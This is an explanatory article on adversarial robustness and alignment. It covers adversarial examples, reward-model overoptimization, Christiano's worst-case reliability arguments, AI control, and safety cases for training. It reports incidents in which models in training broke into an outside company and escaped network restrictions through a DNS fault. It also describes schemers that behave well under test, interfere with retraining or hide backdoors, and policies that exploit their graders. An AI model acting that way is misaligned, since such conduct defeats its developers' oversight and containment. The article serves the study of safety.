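# Adversarial robustness as a precondition for alignment

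## Average-case and worst-case reliability

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep working correctly when a person or a process is searching for inputs that make it fail. Alignment is the task of building AI systems that do what their designers intend. Some alignment researchers argue that alignment depends on robustness, because a system that behaves well on average may still fail disastrously once, and because training can itself become a search for failures.

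### What training optimizes

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. To train one, engineers collect examples, each of them an input *x* with its correct output *y*, and choose a loss function *L* that measures how wrong the model's answer is. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ in small steps to bring down the average loss over the examples. The hope is that this also brings down the expected loss,

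$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(\theta, x, y)],$$

which is the average over the whole distribution *D* that the examples came from. Average-case performance means how well a system does in this sense, in expectation over a given distribution of inputs. Worst-case performance means how badly it does on the worst input, or the worst distribution, in a stated set.

Average-case and worst-case reliability can differ greatly, because each kind of input contributes to the expected loss only in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model has a typical loss of 0.1, but a loss of 10 on one kind of input that occurs once in a million. That kind adds 0.00001 to the average. Fixing it completely would lower the expected loss only as much as a 0.01% improvement on ordinary inputs. A training set of 100,000 examples also has about a 90% chance of containing no such input.

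Average loss gives no weight to inputs outside the distribution it is computed over. A brief by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which cannot classify a fish as a fish if its training included no fish. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that minimizing average loss has been enormously successful, but they object that the resulting models often fail on inputs crafted by an adversary.

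### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model fail. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that networks misclassified images altered so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image classifier labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after the researchers added a faint pattern, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (figures from *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the image). The pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

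The pattern looks like static, but the attacker calculates it pixel by pixel. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether a slight increase in brightness would raise or lower the model's loss, then changes the brightness by a tiny fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Changing one pixel this way has almost no effect, but the effects of many changes add up. If a unit in the network sums *n* inputs with weights of average magnitude *m*, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε*mn*. For a photograph, *n* can exceed a hundred thousand. Random static of the same strength raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels.

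Calling a model robust makes little sense without a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. In the panda case, the attacker knows the network's parameters, can shift each pixel by ε, and wants a wrong label. Other attackers have more freedom. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that a malicious program only has to get past the detector and need not look like any particular harmless program.

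The obvious remedy is adversarial training: finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them, repeatedly. The loop runs as follows.

1. Search, within the threat model, for inputs on which the current model fails.
2. Attach the correct answers to those inputs and train the model on them, often mixed with ordinary examples.
3. Return to the search with the updated model, since its failures may now lie elsewhere.

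Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training on handwritten digits reduced a network's error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still confident in its remaining mistakes, at 81.4% on average. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 91%. So the benefit came from the search for harmful perturbations, since extra variety in the training images did almost nothing.

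Mądry and colleagues later used a stronger search that takes many small steps, and wrote the whole loop as a single min-max problem. Under their strongest attacks, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on digits but only 46% on CIFAR10, a standard set of small color photographs.

Results like these depend on the strength of the attack used to get them. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a published defense that was 92% accurate on ordinary inputs. When he changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack's search, accuracy under attack was 5%.

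### Models that judge other models

In many safety proposals, one model checks another. A classifier that screens for dangerous outputs gives each one a score, say between 0 and 1, and blocks those that score above a threshold its operators choose. Suppose a language model writes a million answers, 100 of them dangerous. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter might miss 20 dangerous answers and block 500 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.05, it might miss only 2 but block 30,000 harmless ones. The numbers are invented, but the tradeoff is general, because lowering the threshold can only increase the number of answers blocked, both harmless and dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues want detectors that catch nearly all real hazards and raise few false alarms, since constant false alarms wear out the people who must respond to them.

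Moving the threshold is a poor defense against adversarial examples. The image classifier mislabeled the panda picture with high confidence. If an attacker can fool a filter as badly as the pattern fooled the classifier, a dangerous answer might score 0.007. To stop it, operators would have to block everything with that score or higher, probably including a great deal of harmless text.

Learned judges are also used in training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps: developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model that scores outputs, and then optimize the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced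 OpenAI's InstructGPT, used human comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". The reward model has learned from a finite set of comparisons, so there is reason to trust it on answers like the ones people compared, but optimization moves the language model toward whatever answers score highest, which may be quite unlike them.

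### Random failure, changed conditions and search

A model can be unreliable in several ways that call for different remedies. In the simplest case, users send ordinary requests like those used in testing, and a small fraction go wrong by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the fraction of bad answers the prompt's elicitation probability. Random failures occur at a stable rate, which can be measured more precisely with more testing.

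Failure under changed conditions is harder to measure because the test no longer matches the world. Hendrycks and colleagues use stop signs as their example. A self-driving car may meet signs that are tilted or half hidden, and signs it should ignore, such as one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. An error rate measured on clear roadside signs does not apply to these cases, even though nobody is trying to fool the car.

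How often failures occur naturally hardly matters once someone or something searches for them. Szegedy and colleagues tested small networks that read handwritten digits. For one of them, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, while changes found by deliberate search, with an average size of 0.058, caused an error on every image. Even with noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. The failures lie in small pockets around each image that random sampling almost never hits but an optimizer finds easily.

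Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference between accident and attack with an analogy from communications. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from a message, lets the receiver detect accidental corruption. It is useless against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum. Detecting forgery requires an authentication code that depends on a secret key. The paper likewise sorts AI risks by intent, placing unintended harm under safety and deliberate attack under security.

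Alignment fits poorly into the division between accidents and attacks. When reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward answers that a reward model overrates, nobody intends any harm. But the process is a search, so it may find failures that a safeguard built for accidents misses, just as a forger can find changes that a checksum doesn't detect. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, takes this view in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), where the "adversary" may simply be the standard algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters.

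### One failure in a million

Random failures alone can be a serious problem at scale. Take a model that fails once in a million uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the rule for the expected number of failures, which is the number of uses times the failure probability. Over a billion uses that makes

$$10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000 \text{ failures.}$$

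Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to Jones and colleagues, so a model that fails once in a million queries could fail a thousand times in a day. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, and a test with 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1% chance of producing a failure at that rate. If the stakes are so high that even one failure is too many, the rate would have to be well below one in a billion to make a billion uses without a failure likely.

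A failure rate of one in a million is also hard to achieve. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates on school mathematics problems for models that had nearly saturated the benchmark. On one problem template, the rate was 254 failures per million for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 614 per million for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some other combinations of model and template produced no failures, but the upper bound on their failure rate was still about five in a million. These are small models and a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem is not catastrophic, so the figures don't directly measure dangerous behavior. They do show that a model with accuracy above 99% can still fail hundreds of times more often than one in a million.

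The multiplication assumes that uses are independent and that conditions stay fixed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* offers it only as a first approximation that leaves out adversarial use, which is a large omission. Suppose two models each have a failure rate of one in a million. The first has the same small chance of failing on every prompt, while the second always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Ordinary users would see about a thousand failures in a billion uses of either model. But someone who finds the bad prompt for the second model can make it fail on every attempt and tell others how.

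Real failures seem to cluster. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on clinical questions and found that the dangerous errors were concentrated in a small subset of the questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and the study classed 33 of those errors as high-risk. On several questions, high-risk error rates stayed above 60% even when averaged over six ways of deploying the models, which included giving them evidence or letting them look things up. Averages can also hide differences between models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) gave models the same prompts many times and found that failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores.

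### The strong and the weak form of the thesis

The claim that alignment requires robustness has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that alignment is impossible without worst-case robustness. On this view, a system that would do something catastrophic on some input is not aligned, however rare the input, because the input may occur by chance over a long enough deployment, and an adversary may find it much sooner. The weak form is that some components must be robust to the pressure they face. How robust they must be depends on who or what is searching for their failures, how much access it has, and how many attempts it gets.

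*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mostly argues for the weak form. It divides an alignment scheme into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it, and predicts that many schemes will fail because the main system will exploit the helpers. The danger varies with the helper's job. A reward model is under heavy optimization pressure because the main system is trained to raise the score that the reward model assigns. A tool that only audits the finished system is under much less, though there is some if developers use its verdicts to decide which training runs to abandon. The essay subjectively ranks imitation learning, where a system copies human demonstrations, as low to medium risk. It also holds that the main system could be aligned and still exploitable without necessarily being dangerous, which someone who accepts the strong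 form would have to deny.

The same essay put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives at 20%, with 45% for some time afterwards and 35% for never. "Solved" meant only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe, though they could still cheat a system out of some resources. If the strong form is right, those guesses imply at most a 20% chance of having aligned systems in time. The weak form does not imply this limit, because developers could reduce the pressure on fragile components or design schemes that survive the failure of one. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about designing such schemes, which it called fault-tolerant alignment, than about making the models themselves robust.

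## Why alignment researchers came to demand worst-case reliability

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, developed the argument for worst-case reliability in a series of essays between 2016 and 2021. The argument has four premises: some failures are so bad that even one is too many; a widely used system will eventually receive the rare inputs that trigger them; testing will not find all of those inputs beforehand; and retraining the system after such a failure is too late.

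### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A system that learns by trial and error has to take a bad action and lose reward to find out that the action is bad, so trial and error doesn't work for actions that must never happen. Christiano proposed a model of training, called learning with catastrophes, that avoids this problem.

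In his model an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and earns a reward between 0 and 1. During training the developers also have an oracle, which could be an analyst who reads transcripts, that labels any transcript as catastrophic or not. The oracle serves as a catastrophe predicate, a yes-or-no test of whether an output on a given input is a failure that must never happen. Because it also works on invented transcripts, developers can start ruling out catastrophes before the agent has acted in the real world. After deployment there is no time to consult the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript means the method has failed.

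A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, so that people had a right to expect it to cope. One commenter explained that the oracle has to judge the decision, because no agent could pass a test based only on outcomes if the environment could do anything. For example, there would always be some environment in which a car hits a pedestrian whatever the car does.

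Christiano scored a learning method on two separate measures, the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward assuming no catastrophe occurs. A single average would let a car offset a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone by being slightly faster on every other trip, which separate measures don't allow. He compared the method with the best agent that never makes a catastrophic decision.

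With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could search every possible environment before each episode for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and search again. Christiano argued that this process ends if the agent is a competent learner. The number of catastrophes it needs to see is at most the time it would take to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. The obstacle is the search, since an agent that can receive any of ten observations at each of 20 steps could face 10²⁰ different sequences.

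He therefore replaced the exhaustive search with a red team, a second model that stands in for the environment and tries to make the agent fail.

1. The agent and the adversary take turns until they have produced a transcript, with the agent choosing actions and the adversary choosing what the agent observes.
2. If the oracle labels the transcript catastrophic, it goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1. The count of games goes back to zero.
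3. If the transcript is harmless, the adversary receives −1 and the two play again.
4. Once the adversary has gone *N* games without a win, the agent begins a real episode.

The hope is that if the adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and did not expect it to work on its own. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, later tried a version of the loop in which the catastrophe was a story continuation where someone gets injured.

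An idea from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, suggests how much a well-aimed search could reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose developers must choose among several candidate agents and will tolerate a catastrophe with probability τ. If they test on ordinary inputs, the number of trials they need grows with (*b* + 1/τ)², where *b* is the largest possible reward. If they test instead on inputs drawn from an informed guess about which inputs are dangerous, that term becomes (*b* + *a*(ε + *b*))², where ε is the loss of performance they will accept and *a* measures how badly the guess may understate the danger of any input. With *b* = 1, τ = 10⁻⁶, *a* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the term falls from about a trillion to about 12,000.

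The saving depends on two conditions. First, the guess must give some weight to every dangerous input for every candidate, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows which inputs are dangerous. Second, failures during training must do no harm, so the method fails if an AI system can escape its training environment.

### Benign and malign failures

By February 2018, Christiano considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons alignment might be impossible for systems built with existing kinds of machine learning. He argued that powerful systems might quickly cause irreversible damage, so a guarantee about their average behavior on the training distribution was not enough.

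Christiano also narrowed the demand by focusing mainly on malign failures, and his optimism depended on that restriction. In a malign failure, the system applies its competence to a harmful end. For example, a coding assistant might write excellent software but hide a way in for intruders whenever it expects nobody to check. A benign failure is a mistake of incompetence, as when a translation program garbles an unusual sentence. The goal became a model that never gives an output its overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad.

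The overseer would have to be considerably smarter than the model. Christiano hoped to build such an overseer through amplification, in which a person works with the help of many copies of an AI system. He suspected that earlier safety researchers had been pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

The distinction between benign and malign failures is not always clear. Christiano described a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search optimizes for the wrong target, and a small mistake of incompetence becomes a malign failure. He hoped that corrigible systems, which accept correction and don't try to act optimally on their own account, would make the distinction clearer, but he called this hope highly speculative.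 Benign failures can also be catastrophic. The car in his 2016 example might hit the pedestrian because it misread the road, and a method that removes only malign failures would not prevent this.

### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

Adversarial training was one of three techniques Christiano discussed for getting rid of malign failures. Testers who use it never know what they have missed. He asked readers to suppose that it takes 2^*N* seconds to find the *N*th failure. The 25th failure would then take about a year to find, and the 35th more than a thousand years. A thousand times as much computing power would find only ten more failures in the same time. He concluded that because the real world is far more complex than any training procedure, it will inevitably produce kinds of failure that testers cannot find.

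A short calculation shows what this means for deployment. Suppose that failure *N* occurs at random about once in every 2^*N* seconds of operation, in testing and in use alike. After *T* seconds of testing, developers have found and fixed the failures up to about *N* = log₂ *T*. The rates of the remaining failures add up to

$$\sum_{N>\log_2 T} 2^{-N} = \frac{1}{T},$$

so *D* seconds of deployment would bring about *D*/*T* failures. A developer that tests one copy for a year and then runs a thousand copies for a year should expect about a thousand failures. An adversary that finds failures a hundred times faster than ordinary use does would reduce this to about ten. One proposal for speeding up the search lets the adversary describe a failure situation, in what alignment researchers call a pseudo-input, without having to construct it.

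The doubling is an assumption, and Christiano offered no measurements for it. Testing would do much better than this if fixing one failure also fixed many similar ones, or if there were only a few kinds of failure.

Verification aims to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. There are far too many possible inputs to check one by one, so verifiers instead look for a shorter proof of a stronger claim. For instance, a verifier can work out the range of values that each unit in a network may take, and then show that no combination of values within those ranges leads to a bad output. Many of those combinations could never occur, so the method may reject a safe network, but any network that passes is safe on every input the proof covers.

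Specification is the harder problem, because nobody can formally define what counts as catastrophic. Christiano's partial answer was to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. This model would not have to run during deployment, so it could be very slow and careful, and verification would transfer its reliability to a faster system. But developers would still need a reason to trust the model of the overseer.

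Transparency means looking inside the network for signs of how it might fail. Christiano illustrated it with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. From behavior alone, the aliens might conclude that humans always solve the problems they are given. If they could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

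He thought this technique especially promising for malign failures. Training makes a part of a network competent only if that part does something on the training data. A malign failure requires competence, so it must rely on parts that are also active during training but do no harm there. Researchers could therefore look for those parts in the network's activity on ordinary training data, without having to guess the input that would trigger the failure.

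He also warned that if developers use transparency to find failures and repeatedly train them away, they may end up with a model whose remaining failures are the ones they can't see. He thought a developer at all unsure of its methods should treat the discovery of a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and rework the project.

In comments on a 2019 repost of the essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that any of these methods could provide guarantees. Adversarial training has to find every way an agent could fail. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information might do this, but he saw no way for developers to know that it had. He thought the problem of specification ruled out verification unless other methods helped, and that transparency would add safety but no guarantee. He also expected that proving worst-case behavior would take orders of magnitude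 more queries to the specification than training, and that the gap would widen in more complex environments.

Christiano replied that the gap need not be large. If the task is hard to learn but the safety property is easy to satisfy, meaning that some model close to any given model has it, verification might add little to the resources required. Shah agreed that the extra resources were not a clear obstruction. He also withdrew an objection that rested on reading the transparency argument as assuming that AI systems can't generalize beyond their training data. His point about knowing when the search is complete went unanswered. That point is more damaging, because anyone who relies on adversarial training to deploy a system needs a reason to believe that the adversary found everything important.

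Other researchers had taken up related problems in 2018. Scott Garrabrant, in an essay on robustness to scale, asked whether a safety proposal would still work if the AI system became much more capable than expected, or if some of its parts outgrew others. FAR.AI's later worry that main systems might exploit their helpers is an example of this uneven growth. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed, in simulated driving and humanoid control, that random testing can miss an agent's failures entirely. They used the failures of weaker agents to guide their search for failures.

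### Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

Developers usually fix a model's mistakes by collecting them and retraining the model on them. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) describes when that is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behavior over periods much longer than the time it takes to gather new data and retrain. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as developers train it on the new cases. They don't have to anticipate difficult inputs, because the mistakes made before retraining do little harm.

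The formal version compares an AI system with an aligned one over *T* decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, and let *k* be the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is a total loss, relative to the aligned system, of at most

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T}).$$

If ρ = 1 and *k* = 10, and we ignore the constant hidden by the notation, the loss over a million decisions is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is at most 100,000, or 0.001 per decision. The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions.

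This bound still holds when a single action can do catastrophic, irreversible harm, but it is too loose to be useful. If one decision can destroy everything that a million decisions could achieve, ρ is about a million and the bound on the loss is 10 billion, ten thousand times more than there is to lose. Retraining also requires that developers stay in control, so Christiano assumed that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. High-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure during deployment, requires a method that works before the first failure.

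For convex losses, where every step downhill leads toward the best solution, the bound follows from a standard result. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expected something similar to hold for them because an aligned model should not be much harder to find than an unaligned one. He said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

Christiano described a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. People could still lose control there if they did not understand the steps, so developers would still need a good training objective. He chose to work on the training objective first because he knew how to define that problem and was not sure how to formulate the problem of handling catastrophes. Filan (2021) interviewed him that December and introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC),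 which later began a research program on estimating the probability of very rare failures.

Not everyone in the field treats the problem as part of alignment. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, also from 2021, lists robustness and alignment as separate research problems. A reader later commented on *Low stakes alignment* that the low-stakes problem was mostly solved, which would leave catastrophes as the main concern. The reader cited no experiments, and developers were still struggling in 2026 with models that found unintended ways to score well in training.

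### Attackers, schemers and scale

The argument does not depend on an outside attacker or a scheming model (one that pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others), though either would make things worse.

| Premise | What it requires | What an attacker adds | What a scheming model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure can be too many | A system able to do irreversible harm | A wish to cause the worst harm available | The system's own skill in causing it |
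| Rare failures will occur in use | Many uses | The ability to trigger a rare failure repeatedly | A choice of when to fail |
| Testing will miss some failures | Far more use than testing, or failures that are hard to find | A search in places the testers ignored | Good behavior whenever it recognizes a test |
| Retraining comes too late | Harm that arrives faster than retraining | Attacks on many copies at once | Interference with the retraining |

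Scale alone justifies demanding a very low failure rate under realistic conditions, but not worst-case reliability. If nothing is searching for failures, developers can ignore an input that occurs once in 10³⁰ uses, however badly the system would handle it. Requiring acceptable behavior on every possible input makes sense only when something is searching for the exceptions, such as a human attacker, a scheming model that waits for an opportunity, or a training process that rewards whatever fools the reward model.

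The case for focusing on malign failures is also less general than the case for reliability, because a malign failure requires a source for the harmful aim. A scheming model has its own harmful aim, an attacker can supply one, and a slightly wrong objective can produce one without any ill will. Scale creates none of these sources, but it makes each more likely to show up.

### Safety cases for training

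Christiano's 2016 model let an agent fail during training because it assumed those failures did no harm. Company policies made a similar assumption for years. In 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before deploying it, but required safeguards during development only if a model reached the higher "Critical" threshold.

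Two incidents in 2026 contradicted this assumption. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On September 20, a model in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to get past its network restrictions. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In both incidents, models took actions their developers had not authorized before public release and without any outside attacker.

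On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, OpenAI said, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries. OpenAI called the idea of using them for training an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

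OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. One guideline, close to Christiano's warning about transparency, is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions. The guidelines also include worst-case stress tests. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a member of another team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and that each senior reviewer can veto the training run. If nobody responds in time to a priority alert, the run pauses automatically.

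The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that following all of it would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was uneasy about its reliance on enumerating risks, which is open to Shah's objection that developers cannot tell when their search is complete. He also wanted attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would include the near misses that Christiano thought should make a developer reconsider.

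With a safety case of this kind, OpenAI wants to show that the model, its sandbox and its monitors together keep the risk acceptable, whereas Christiano's goal in 2018 was a model that would never produce a catastrophic output. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and relies heavily on containment.

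Several layers of defense can stop many more dangerous actions than one if they fail independently. If a sandbox lets through one dangerous action in 100 and a monitor misses one in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But the two rates no longer multiply this way if a model searches for actions that defeat both layers. To find such gaps, OpenAI has its strongest models attack the containment system continuously. This is much like the red-team loop Christiano described, but aimed at the sandbox.

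Outside evaluators will check part of the argument. Apollo Research, one of four organizations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three could be true of a model that is waiting for a better opportunity, so a lot depends on whether monitors could detect its reasoning.

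OpenAI gave monitoring the same priority at the end of November. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It also proposed that the criteria for the first threshold focus on how well people can monitor the models, since this has become harder as capabilities have grown. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. The monitors are themselves models trained to judge. In the system that Help Net Security describes, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators.

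## How trained systems exploit the models that score them

Monitors, graders and reward models are all trained to score other models' outputs. One that scores ordinary answers accurately can still make serious errors when another model is trained against its scores, even if nobody plans an attack.

### From training to attack

A reward model *R* learns from human comparisons between two answers to the same prompt *x*. Developers train it to minimize the average of

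$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big),$$

where *y_w* is the answer people preferred, *y_l* is the one they rejected, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. This loss pushes the scores in the right direction for the pairs in the data, but it puts no direct constraint on other answers.

Developers then train the language model, which researchers call the policy, to earn high scores.

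1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.
3. Some answers score well because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them. The algorithm receives only the score, so it reinforces both.
4. The policy now writes more answers of the overrated kind. Some of these variations score higher still, and the algorithm reinforces them in turn.

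Training selects for reward model errors that inflate the score. Errors that underrate good answers don't offset these, because the policy stops writing those answers and the errors then have no further effect. Training also moves the policy toward unusual answers, where errors that inflate the score are likely to be larger.

Even picking the highest-scoring answer from a longer list can be enough to exploit a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge", but out of a hundred, the top answer was about a tornado. The small model's top score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from a much larger reward model, which stood in for human judgment, fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single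 question are noisy, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the small model's top answer was about a pothole, and the larger model rated it slightly above the sponge.

### Main systems and their helpers

Adam Gleave and his colleagues at FAR.AI generalized this problem in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay that divides alignment schemes into a main system and the helpers that train or check it. They assumed the helpers have exploitable flaws, partly because attackers had beaten even superhuman Go programs. Whether the main system exploits those flaws then depends on its ability and incentive to do so.

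A main system's ability to exploit a helper depends on its computing power and its information about the helper. It might have only rough information about how the helper works, be able to query it and see the results, or have its full parameters and code. The incentive to exploit the helper is strongest when the helper supplies the training signal. FAR.AI subjectively rated five kinds of proposal on both ability and incentive.

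| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification of an imitation-trained model | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests or transparency methods | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

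Imitation learning gets a lower rating than reinforcement learning because it rewards matching a fixed set of human demonstrations, so a strange answer that no demonstrator would give earns nothing. The closest thing to cheating is memorizing the demonstrations, which FAR.AI considered relatively harmless. An imitator might still develop goals of its own and hide them from other checks. The method's main drawback is that it reaches only about human performance.

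Amplification tries to overcome that limit by having an imitation-trained model answer hard questions with the help of copies of itself. The model has little incentive to exploit its copies, because it has a reason to avoid questions that would confuse them. But it has good information about its own weaknesses, which the copies share, and one bad answer deep in a tree of questions could cause errors in the rest.

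FAR.AI rated the incentive to exploit auditing tools as medium because a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model that failed one check. The company will probably adjust the training and try again, and each retry is another chance to produce a model that passes without being safe.

The table groups all reward models together, although some are much harder to exploit than others and some training runs optimize much harder against their scores. Measuring those differences requires an experiment in which researchers know the true quality of every answer.

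### How the true score rises and falls

In a 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge, because human judgments are expensive, and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of them for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold judge.

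They used two kinds of optimization. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the policy itself. To measure how far each method had moved the policy π from its starting point π₀, they used the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

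which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π favors answers that π₀ rarely gave. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. In both formulas the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The falling part is overoptimization, which means pushing a learned score so far that the quality it was meant to measure declines.

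The best-of-*n* curve is easy to work through because its KL divergence is exactly log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2 and has a height of 1.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
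| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

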